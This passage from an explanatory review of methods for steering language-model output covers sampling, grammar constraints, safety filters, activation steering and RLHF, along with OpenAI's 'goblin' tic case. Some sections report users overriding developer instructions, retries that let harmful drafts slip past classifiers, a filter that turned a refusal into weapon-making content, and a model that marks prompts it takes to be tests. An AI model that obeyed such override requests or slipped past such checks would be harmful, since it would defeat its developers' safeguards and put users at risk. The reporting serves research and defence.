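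Their method, GUARD, therefore combines training with rejection sampling. It trains a second model, a′, to approximate g, then discards any drafts from a′ that fail the test. This check guarantees that every released text passes, and the training reduces the number of drafts discarded. The released texts follow a distribution g′, which can still differ from g because a′ may make some permitted texts too likely relative to others.

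Kim and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions with the *KL divergence*:

KL(g‖a′) = Σ g(y) · log(g(y) / a′(y))

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows when a′ rarely writes texts that are common under g. Their second theorem splits it into two parts:

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(AR)

AR is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts from a′ that pass. The first part is the distortion that remains in the released texts, and the second reflects how many drafts are discarded. With natural logarithms, the second part is 0.69 at an acceptance rate of 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Neither part can be negative, so bringing a′ closer to g limits both. Raising the acceptance rate alone does not necessarily limit the distortion.

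The program trains a′ on drafts that a′ writes, discarding those that fail the test. It weights each remaining draft y in proportion to a(y)/a′(y), so a text that a′ already writes too often has less influence. Few drafts pass at the beginning, so Kim and colleagues first prompt for the required property and train on the results.

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". The original model did so in 0.23% of drafts, and the trained model in 41.6%. This reduced the average number of drafts per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. Training used 800,000 drafts. If only drafts are counted, the trained model saves that many after about 1,850 accepted texts. A different test would require new training.

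The trained model's outputs still diverged from the ideal distribution g by 0.63. Kim and colleagues also tried a simple rule that added "amazing" as the last token whenever it hadn't appeared earlier. Every text passed, but the divergence was 6.06. The original model's divergence is −log(0.0023), or about 6.07, so by this measure the rule's outputs were about as far from g as those of a model without any steering.

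Prompting followed by rejection sampling produced a different distortion. The word "amazing" clustered near the start of the texts, and the texts were more alike, with an average semantic similarity of 0.488, compared with 0.365 under g and 0.372 for the trained model.

The other experiment used a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on short stories. The model had to continue an unhappy opening into a story whose last sentence scored above 0.98 for joy on an emotion classifier. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, so each accepted story took about three drafts on average instead of 200. Both experiments used small models and short texts, and the second used only five story openings. They show that the method can work, but acceptance rates may be very different for long answers from a current model.

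### Correcting the distortion with weights

A program can also keep the mask and correct the resulting distribution. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use *importance weights*. At each step, the program records L, the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens before the mask removed the others. The weight of a finished text is the product of these values:

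w = L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ

In the example with two openings, suppose the next token decides whether a text passes. A text that begins with A then has a weight of 0.01, and one that begins with B has 0.99. Among 100 masked drafts, about 50 begin with each opening, so the A drafts have a total weight of about 0.5 and the B drafts about 49.5. If the program picks one draft at random in proportion to its weight, it picks an A draft about 1% of the time, which matches g. But it used about half its computing on A drafts, which it rarely picks.

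*Sequential Monte Carlo* reduces this waste by writing several drafts at once and updating their weights as they grow. It periodically drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high weights. In the example, most of the A drafts would disappear soon after the opening. The method can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a partly written program to see whether it causes an error.

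Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. They report that small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times their size. It also outperformed methods that checked only at the end, while using a fifth to a tenth as many drafts. However, the model still has to write several drafts for each answer. The result approaches g as the number of drafts grows, but is only approximate with a few.

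Masking can also be slow because a vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens, and for some tests the program has to check each one separately. *Adaptive rejection sampling* draws one token, checks it and, if it fails, removes it before drawing again. The first token that passes follows the same distribution as under a full mask. Lipkin and colleagues found that this took 0.13 seconds per text in a pattern-matching task, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking.

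This shortcut keeps masking's distortion, and it also leaves the program without L, because nobody has added up the permitted probabilities. Lipkin and colleagues estimate L by continuing to draw until a second token passes:

L̂ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and n is the total number of rejections. Suppose the model gives 60% probability to a single forbidden token and 40% to permitted ones. The estimate is then 1 in 16% of cases, 0.5 in 24% and 0.2 in 60%. These average to 0.4, the correct value. Individual estimates are noisy, but sequential Monte Carlo can use them because they are right on average.

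Lipkin and colleagues compared an unrestricted model, checking at each step without weights, and the corrected method with five drafts:

| Task and measure | Unrestricted | Checked at each step | Corrected | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, correct result | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 0.79 / 1.07 / 5.33 |
| JSON, valid document | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 2.37 / 3.78 / 10.51 |
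| Planning goals, correct goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% | 1.07 / 0.77 / 2.62 |
| Molecules, drug-likeness from 0 to 1 | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.52 / 0.58 / 1.52 |
| Text patterns, matching text | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.36 |

The correction made no difference for molecules and patterns. In those tasks, the check at each step allowed a token only if some valid text could still follow, so the model never reached a dead end. The correction helped most with planning goals, where the check was less exact. For database queries, the simpler method of writing ten complete queries and discarding the invalid ones did almost as well. It gave 60.0% correct results in 2.76 seconds, about half the time the corrected method took.

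*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) starts with one permitted text and repeatedly either keeps it or replaces it with a newly proposed one. The probability of replacement depends on how likely the two texts are under g and under the model that proposed them. After enough steps, the current text is distributed according to g, but the model may need several drafts to produce each proposal that passes the test.

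Kim and colleagues tested this on the "amazing" task, starting from a deliberately poor approximation to g. Halving the distortion took ten times as much computing as GUARD's rejection sampling, and reducing it to a tenth took 50 times as much. A variant of rejection sampling that also discards some permitted texts, so that overrepresented ones appear less often, needed only 1.36 times as much to halve the distortion and almost ten times as much to reduce it to a tenth. Kim and colleagues measured distortion only by where "amazing" appeared, so they may have missed other differences.

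### Grammars and structured output

Hard constraints work best when another program will read the output. A *grammar* is a set of rules for building valid texts. In JSON's grammar, for example, an object consists of name-value pairs between curly brackets. At each step, the decoding program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and masks the rest. If the shop's assistant has written `{"price":`, it can continue with a number but not with a closing bracket. The decoding program allows the end token only when the structure is complete.

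For regular expressions and the grammars of most data formats, software can do much of this work in advance, which makes it practical to check every token. Capable models also tend to follow a familiar format without help, so the mask has little effect. In the pattern-matching task, Lipkin and colleagues typically had to check only two or three tokens before finding a permitted one. When the model already gives almost all its probability to valid tokens, each L is close to 1 and the distortion is small.

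The guarantee still holds only if the program checks the whole requirement and lets the model finish. A document that is valid so far can end up invalid if generation reaches a length limit before the last bracket. In the JSON experiment above, each document had to match a *schema*, a description of its required fields and their types. The program could detect only some violations before the document was complete, which helps explain why step-by-step checking produced valid documents just 78.1% of the time. If the document is invalid at the end, the program has to discard it and try again.

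A grammar also doesn't guarantee that the content is right. In the database task, the constraint enforced valid SQL, the language of database queries, but the researchers scored whether the query returned the right result. Even with the corrected method, only 60.8% of queries did. A valid query can look up the wrong customer, and a product description can have a valid number in its price field that isn't the shop's price.

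### Filtering tokens by a safety score

A developer who wants safe answers has no grammar to enforce, but can use a score instead. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter meant to prevent unsafe answers while leaving safe ones alone. The *value* V of a partial answer is the probability that the original model would complete it safely. At each step, the filter removes every token that would bring V below a threshold c and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. If V never falls below c, the model writes exactly what it would have written without the filter.

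Their strongest results assume that V is exact and that a permitted token is always available. For every prompt, the filtered model then gives a safe answer with probability at least c, and is at least as likely to do so as the original model. The definitions imply the even stronger result that an exact filter with any threshold above zero would block the last token of every unsafe answer, because a finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. After the first token, there would also always be a permitted token, because the value of a partial answer is the average over its possible next tokens, so at least one of them must be as safe as the answer so far.

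Even this exact filter wouldn't produce g. In the earlier example, opening A has a value of 0.01 and opening B has 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 removes A, while a threshold of 0.005 leaves the openings at 50/50. To get the correct 1-to-99 split, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by its value. Loula and colleagues note that this kind of weighting is exact, but that computing the required values is usually infeasible.

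The exact filter also comes with a limit on unnecessary changes. Among answers that would have been safe anyway, the share it alters is at most

c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability that the original model answers a prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts behind these safe answers. If p is 86% for every prompt and c is 0.2, the limit is about 4%.

In practice, Einbinder and colleagues have to estimate V. They train a small network on the model's activations, using answers that a language model has labelled safe or unsafe. Both safety guarantees then no longer hold, since a wrong score can block a safe token or allow an unsafe one.

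Unnecessary changes can still be limited, but by a different argument. The developer collects safe answers that the network hasn't seen, finds the lowest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share α of these scores fall below it. On average, the filter then alters at most a share α of new safe answers. This holds if the new and collected answers are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of prompts and answers. A change in what users ask can break this assumption. The limit holds for any score, even random numbers, so it is not evidence that the filter can detect harm.

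The program that Einbinder and colleagues tested is less strict than the filter in their proofs. It draws up to 40 candidates for each token, and if all of them score below the threshold, it uses the highest-scoring one anyway. These are its results on HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless, where 84% of the original model's answers were safe:

| Limit α | Answers left unchanged | Answers judged safe | Answers with a below-threshold token | Tokens per second |
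|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 83.0% | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 89.5% | 1.5% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 44.2% | 93.5% | 4.5% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 31.4% | 96.0% | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 12.8% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 44.7 |

At α = 0.05, the filter changed about 17% of the answers without measurably improving safety. If it changed no more than 5% of the safe answers, those account for only about 4 of the 17 percentage points. It must then have changed most of the answers that would have been unsafe, apparently often replacing one unsafe continuation with another. This estimate is rough because the safety figures have standard errors of up to about 3 points.

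The filter clearly improved safety at higher settings, but it changed more than half the answers. Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with three methods that use the same score to reweight, rerank or resample tokens. The filter kept answers closer to the original model's than those methods did, but on one of the three datasets its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was no better.

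The filter sometimes turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the original model declined to help and suggested safer interests. The filter changed the wording partway through the refusal, and the model went on to describe how one is made.

### When the test itself is wrong

Rejection sampling can guarantee that every released text passes the test, and it can leave the permitted texts in their original proportions. It still doesn't fully solve the problem of steering because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, this guarantee also covers only what the test measures.

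Their own story experiment includes texts that the test misjudged. One story about an uncle who couldn't afford health care ended "Best of luck! Ever!" The classifier gave its ending a joy score above 0.98, so the story passed, but few readers would call it a happy ending. The ideal distribution g includes such stories too, so a better approximation to g wouldn't remove them.

Learned tests can make mistakes at several stages. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with their language-model judge on 256 of 280 answers, or 91.4%. Their scoring network learned from that judge's labels and added errors of its own. On one dataset, at a threshold of 0.5, it recognised only 53% of unsafe answers from the first quarter of the text. The same judge then scored the filtered answers, so mistakes that the network learned from the judge don't show up in the reported safety rates.

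Redrawing until a draft passes can make a classifier's misses much more harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful drafts and wrongly rejects 0.5% of harmless ones. On ordinary prompts where 1% of drafts are harmful, this method, called rejection sampling, reduces the harmful share of released texts to about 0.05%. But if a user asks for something dangerous and 99% of the drafts are harmful, about 5% of all drafts will be harmful and pass (0.99 × 0.05), while about 1% will be harmless and pass (0.01 × 0.995). About 83% of the texts released for that prompt will then be harmful.

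This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent from draft to draft. If they are, refusing after three failed drafts would reduce the chance of releasing a harmful text to about 14%, and refusing after the first would reduce it to 5%. A developer with an exact test can safely retry as often as the budget allows, but with a learned test, each retry gives a harmful text another chance to pass.

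## Reweighting associations inside the model

The methods described so far add text to the prompt, restrict the choice of tokens or check finished text. A developer who runs the network can also change its activations, the intermediate numbers it uses to compute the logits. This method, called *activation steering*, can strengthen or weaken an association, such as the one between a shop's goods and the word "cheap". Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, takes little compute to run and leaves the weights unchanged.

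### From examples to a direction

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers to form a running total called the *residual stream*. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the residual stream. Adding or subtracting that direction makes the concept more or less prominent in the output.

A *steering vector* is an estimate of such a direction. To make one, the shop could collect pairs of prompts that are alike except that one leads the model to call the goods cheap. A program runs the model on both prompts, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer, and averages the differences over all n pairs:

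v = (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Subtracting the activations removes what the two prompts have in common, and averaging over pairs reduces the differences specific to any one pair. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour and records the activations at the last token of the prompt.

While the model runs, the program changes the activations at the chosen layer to

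h′ = h + αv

A positive strength α encourages the behaviour and a negative one discourages it, so the shop would use a negative α. Developers usually find a good layer and strength by trying several.

Adding the vector after the last layer would act much like a logit bias. Apart from a final rescaling, only one matrix multiplication would remain, so each token's logit would change by a fixed amount in every context. If the program adds the vector at an earlier layer, the later layers process the changed numbers together with the rest of the text. The vector can then affect a whole subject instead of particular words, but its effect is harder to predict. A steering vector is a soft pressure in both cases because the logits stay finite.

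### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that finds directions without needing contrasting examples. It learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers try to work out what each entry, called a *feature*, means from the texts in which it is most active. One feature might respond to low prices and another to apologies. To steer with a feature, the program adds its direction to the activations, as it would a steering vector.

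A feature that responds to a subject doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes about it. Khan and colleagues looked for features related to refusal in dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 entries. They kept the 300 that were active more often on prompts about safety than on neutral text. They then adjusted each one and discarded those that barely changed the model's output probabilities, which left between 75 and 300, depending on the model and layer.

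SAE features have performed poorly on AxBench, a public benchmark that tests how well a method brings a given concept into a model's answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 of 0.191 for SAE features, 0.322 for difference-of-means vectors and 1.075 for a prompt. SAE features also did worse than a prompt at suppressing words in the Taboo experiment.

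### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can strengthen the behaviour it is supposed to weaken, whereas lowering a token's logit always makes that token less likely. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs in many of their datasets.

An average can hide this. If a vector moves 55% of inputs one step towards the target and 45% one step away, the average is still a gain of 0.1 steps. For many behaviours, even the typical input hardly responded, and Tan and colleagues call these unsteerable.

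Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and part of the variation in how well a vector worked came from which answer option stood for the target behaviour, not from the behaviour. They had balanced the options in the examples used to build the vectors, so the bias probably came from the model itself.

Braun investigated why some behaviours respond better to steering than others, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. One of the best predictors was how closely the differences between the paired examples aligned. Steering was more reliable when they pointed in similar directions, which Braun measured with *cosine similarity*. This is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

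Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), which is close to both. If the differences are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the average is (1.5, 1.5), which is 45 degrees away from each. If they are (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is (0.5, 0), and adding it pushes the second input away from the target. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the average can still be a poor match for individual differences when a behaviour takes different forms in different contexts.

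The other predictor was how well the vector's direction separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it. If the two groups overlap along that direction, moving an activation along it does not reliably turn one kind of example into the other. A developer can calculate both predictors before steering the model.

Better prompts for collecting the examples may not help much. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they produced vectors with different directions but similar overall performance, and that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence comes from correlations in one older model answering multiple-choice questions, so it supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

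### Finding a strength that works

Weak steering may have no effect, and strong steering can reduce the output to repetition. Khan and colleagues tried strengths up to 20 and recorded the lowest one at which each feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features at layer 20 achieved this increase, most at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The researchers excluded about 24% of the results at that layer because they were too degenerate.

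The same setting can have a very different effect at another layer. In the small model, activations were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the program scaled its push in proportion. The output collapsed at layer 24, and the researchers left that layer out of their main analysis. In Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 features reached the threshold at layer 20, but only 54 of 100 did at layer 36. These counts are probably too low, because the refusal-phrase list missed many refusals.

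Pushing on one feature also affects others that point in similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 3 along one moves the activations by 1.2 along the other, so a developer may need a weaker push. Features with many close neighbours generally required weaker pushes, and in Gemma-2-9B the neighbours of the easiest features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of the hardest. This geometry helped rank the features but could not predict the strength each one needed. In Qwen3-8B it didn't even rank the features that responded.

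The same spillover could cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* compared such effects in three models. In all three, the most prominent pattern involved elaborate and terse answers, so a developer who steers for something else may find that answers become longer or shorter. The behaviours with the most links to others differed between models, so results from one model are only a partial guide to another.

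### Steering compared with prompting

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* to find out whether these side effects are worth accepting. Most of the methods change activations, but the comparison also included two kinds of prompt and two kinds of further training. Each method had to make a concept appear in answers to ordinary requests. For each of the 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of example answers, with the concept present in only one answer of each pair. GPT-4o-mini then rated how clearly the concept appeared in each steered answer, from 0 to 2.

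Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects into one score. The measures covered the relevance and fluency of the answers, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, and how models handled harmful and harmless requests. The researchers expressed each loss as a share of the measure's full scale and averaged the eleven results, so a combined score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

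On both models, no activation method beat the better prompt at making the concept prominent without causing more side effects. That prompt was an instruction written by a language model specifically for the concept. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, learns a direction at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token, imitating the effect of a prompt. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

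Results for 50 of the concepts on the smaller model show what different methods lost. All the ratings run from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
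| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS (trained vector) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The simple difference of means had the smallest effect in the table and damaged fluency the most. Methods that learned their direction by training on whole answers generally had a better trade-off between effect and damage than methods that only compared activations. Changing the language often left the concept in place but increased the damage. For the difference of means, the gain stayed at 0.31 while the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

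A-PSR made concepts clearly more prominent than prompting did, and a developer who needs that may accept its drawbacks. Developers can also adjust the strength of activation methods, whereas the researchers tested each prompt at only one setting.

The combined score also depends on how a developer weighs the side effects. A score of 0.12 could mean an even loss across all eleven measures, or the collapse of one ability with small losses elsewhere. Yang and colleagues recalculated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When they drew weights evenly from all possible combinations, in more than 99.8% of cases no other method beat the prompt on both concept and side effects. When a few measures carried most of the weight, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. An activation method could therefore be the better choice for someone who cares about only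 one or two side effects.

The test may favour some methods over others. Most activation methods acted at layer 20 in both models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller network but only halfway through the larger. The task was also unusual because the prompts told the model to include the concept even where it didn't fit the question, so succeeding meant losing some relevance. A company that wants a politer tone would not have to sacrifice relevance to get it.

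Prompting also worked better than steering vectors on a quite different behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that writes a special marker when a prompt looks like a test. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's rate almost to zero.

### Suppression when users push back

The best case for activation steering comes from situations in which a user tries to override an instruction. Wu and colleagues tested this with *reference-free preference steering* (RePS), a way of training a steering vector on pairs of answers. For each request x there is an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that contains the concept. With the vector switched on, training tries to increase

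Δ = (β / |yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ | x) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y | x)

Dividing by the number of tokens, |yᶜ| or |y|, keeps long answers from counting more than short ones. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the original model assigns yᶜ a much lower probability than y. The loss is log(1 + exp(−Δ)), as in DPO, but Δ is not measured against a frozen copy of the model. Wu and colleagues argue that a comparison with the original model would restrict the vector, because that model would hardly ever write answers with an unrelated concept.

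The same training also teaches the vector w to remove the concept. In this half, the ordinary answer is the preferred one, and the program changes the activations to

h′ = h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) · w

This deletes the part of the activation that points along w. If w is (2, 0) and the activation h is (3, 1), the result is (0, 1). An activation that points away from w does not change.

When the task was to add a concept, RePS narrowed the gap with prompting but usually still scored lower. It scored higher than a prompt at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B (0.756 vs. 0.698), but lower at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (0.892 vs. 1.075) and on Gemma-3-27B (1.269 vs. 1.547).

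To test suppression, Wu and colleagues applied the vectors with negative strengths and reversed the concept rating, so that an answer without the concept scored highest. They ran one test with requests that encouraged the model to use the concept, and another in which the user told the model to disregard its instructions:

| Model and method | Requests that invite the concept | Requests to disregard instructions |
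|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, prompt before the user's message | 1.297 | 0.427 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompt after the user's message | not tested | 0.171 |
| Gemma-3-12B, RePS vector | 1.035 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompt before the user's message | 1.258 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompt after the user's message | not tested | 0.135 |
| Gemma-3-27B, RePS vector | 1.031 | 0.734 |

The prompt did better in the first test and the vector did much better in the second. A likely reason is that the developer's and the user's instructions are both text that the model has learned to follow, so one can override the other. The vector isn't part of the text, so a user can't cancel it just by asking. Wu and colleagues also found that the better a model was at following instructions, the more easily a user could get it to ignore the developer's.

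The columns of the table aren't directly comparable, because the first test used 100 concepts and the second used 20 rules about form and content that a program could check. A low score can mean that the concept appeared, that the answer ignored the request or that the writing was poor, so the scores are not failure rates. The choice of layer also made a large difference. In the second test on Gemma-2-9B, RePS scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31.

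These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who tested how well methods add a concept but not how well they suppress one or withstand a user's attempts to undo them. Wu and colleagues tested suppression and resistance to users, but measured no side effects beyond relevance and fluency, so a vector that resists users well could still damage the model's mathematics or truthfulness. For ordinary requests, a prompt did better in most comparisons in both studies.

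### Changing only the intended behaviour

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined whether steering leaves closely related behaviour unchanged, a property they call *specificity*. They found steering that reduced needless refusals largely preserved refusals of harmful requests but weakened them under adversarial prompts.

The same thing happened in a second test, which aimed to make models rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The shop might want this so that its assistant uses the latest price list instead of old prices. Steering did this without harming fluency, general knowledge or answers to questions that came without a text. But it also made the models more easily misled by irrelevant or misleading text. Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their review of earlier work,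 they found that researchers had usually checked fluency or general ability but almost never related behaviour under difficult conditions.

### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

Associations inside a model can also survive training that appears to have removed them. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained only to continue text, with the aligned version, trained further to be helpful and safe.

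The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. In direct prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with statements linking, for example, "black" to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In indirect prompts, they asked it to match the words itself. A model without the stereotype would reject nearly all the direct statements and, in the matching task, pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

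| Test | Base model | Aligned model | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment training had nearly eliminated the bias in direct answers while increasing it in word associations. A developer who tested the model only with direct questions would have concluded that the bias was almost gone.

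Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model doesn't recognise these word pairs as being about race, so they don't trigger what it has learned about avoiding racial bias. When the prompts used names associated with Black and white people instead of "black" and "white", the rate fell to 38.5%. When the prompts described the words as colours, the rate was 93.6%, about the same as without any explanation.

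To test how the model interpreted "black" and "white", researchers copied the activations for those words into a prompt asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They measured how much the copied activations raised the probability of "colour" and subtracted the rise for "race". The aligned version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.188, almost the same as when the original prompt mentioned colour. Names gave −0.345, a strong shift towards race. The base model scored −0.022, so it treated both meanings as about equally likely.

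This leaves some doubt about what the matching task measures. If the model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may partly reflect the common use of dark colours to symbolise evil or danger. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its cause.

Their remedy was to make race more prominent in the model instead of suppressing it. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the 8B model during the matching task. The rate of stereotyped pairs fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

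Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms worked better, lowering the rate to 42.4%. Changing only the first 20 layers gave almost the same result, 42.3%, while changing only the last 12 gave 58.7%. A rate of 50% is neutral, so in the first two cases the model now linked "white" with the negative word slightly more often.

These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they don't fully explain the contrast in the larger model. The aligned 8B model was biased even when asked directly, agreeing with 61.1% of the stereotyped statements, whereas the 70B model had looked unbiased. The researchers also didn't directly observe a safety mechanism that switches on when the model recognises race.

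Fine-tuning the early layers also reduced agreement with the direct statements to 11.5%. Changing all the layers reduced it to 0.5%, but that model often made positive remarks without answering the question, even when the prompt contained enough information to answer it. This happened in 16.8% of its responses, compared with 3.7% after fine-tuning only the early layers and 0.7% before any fine-tuning.

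## Training the preference in: rewards and cost limits

Steering activations requires intervening every time the model runs, whereas training changes the weights once and the new behaviour persists. Chat assistants get much of their behaviour from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score answers. The language model then writes many new answers, and a training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

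Reward models usually follow the *Bradley–Terry* rule, under which people choose answer A over answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), as before. If A scores 1 point higher than B, people should choose A 73% of the time.

### A reward as a reweighting

A model trained only to raise its score tends to write worse answers. The training program therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref, and tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

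average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the new model, x a prompt and y an answer. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the best solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Their proof shows that any other model q falls short of this one by exactly β · KL(q‖π), which is zero only if q and π are the same. DPO, one of the methods for training away banned phrases, comes from solving the same formula for r.

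The formula works like a logit bias on whole texts. With β = 0.5, a 1-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by e², or about 7.4. Suppose the shop's model calls the goods cheap in 90% of its descriptions, and the reward model gives those descriptions 1 point less than the others. After ideal training, the shop's model would still call the goods cheap 55% of the time. A 3-point difference would reduce the share to about 2%.

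A finite reward, like a finite logit bias, never removes an answer entirely, so however large, it is still a soft pressure. To turn this formula into the ideal distribution g, which contains only texts that pass a test, the developer would have to give every failing text a reward of minus infinity.

In the formula, each prompt also has its own distribution, so a reward for answers to one prompt doesn't affect answers to another. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training can change answers that nobody scored.

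### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming at the time.

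A few months later, GPT-5.4 used the words even more. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which prompted the model to be playful and to treat the world as complex and strange. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

The prompt explained part of this difference, but not why the words became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

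OpenAI published neither the size of this advantage nor the value of β it used, but a small advantage can be enough to cause a 175% rise. At β = 0.5, an advantage of about half a point would make a rare kind of text 2.75 times as common.

Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As creature words became more common in those outputs, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the prompt. The ideal formula rules out this kind of spread, but it can happen in practice because the same weights produce both sets of outputs.

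OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some playful answers contain "goblin", so the model begins to use the word more often. Developers then use some of its outputs as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The next round of training starts from a model that already uses the word more often. If each round multiplied the frequency by 2.75, two rounds would multiply it by about 7.6.

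OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. OpenAI compared outputs and tracked word frequencies during training, but the report describes no experiment comparing the same model trained with and without the reward. The parallel rise in the two conditions supports the idea that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. The loop through reused outputs is plausible, since the words were in the data, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase the loop caused.

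### Repairing a trained habit

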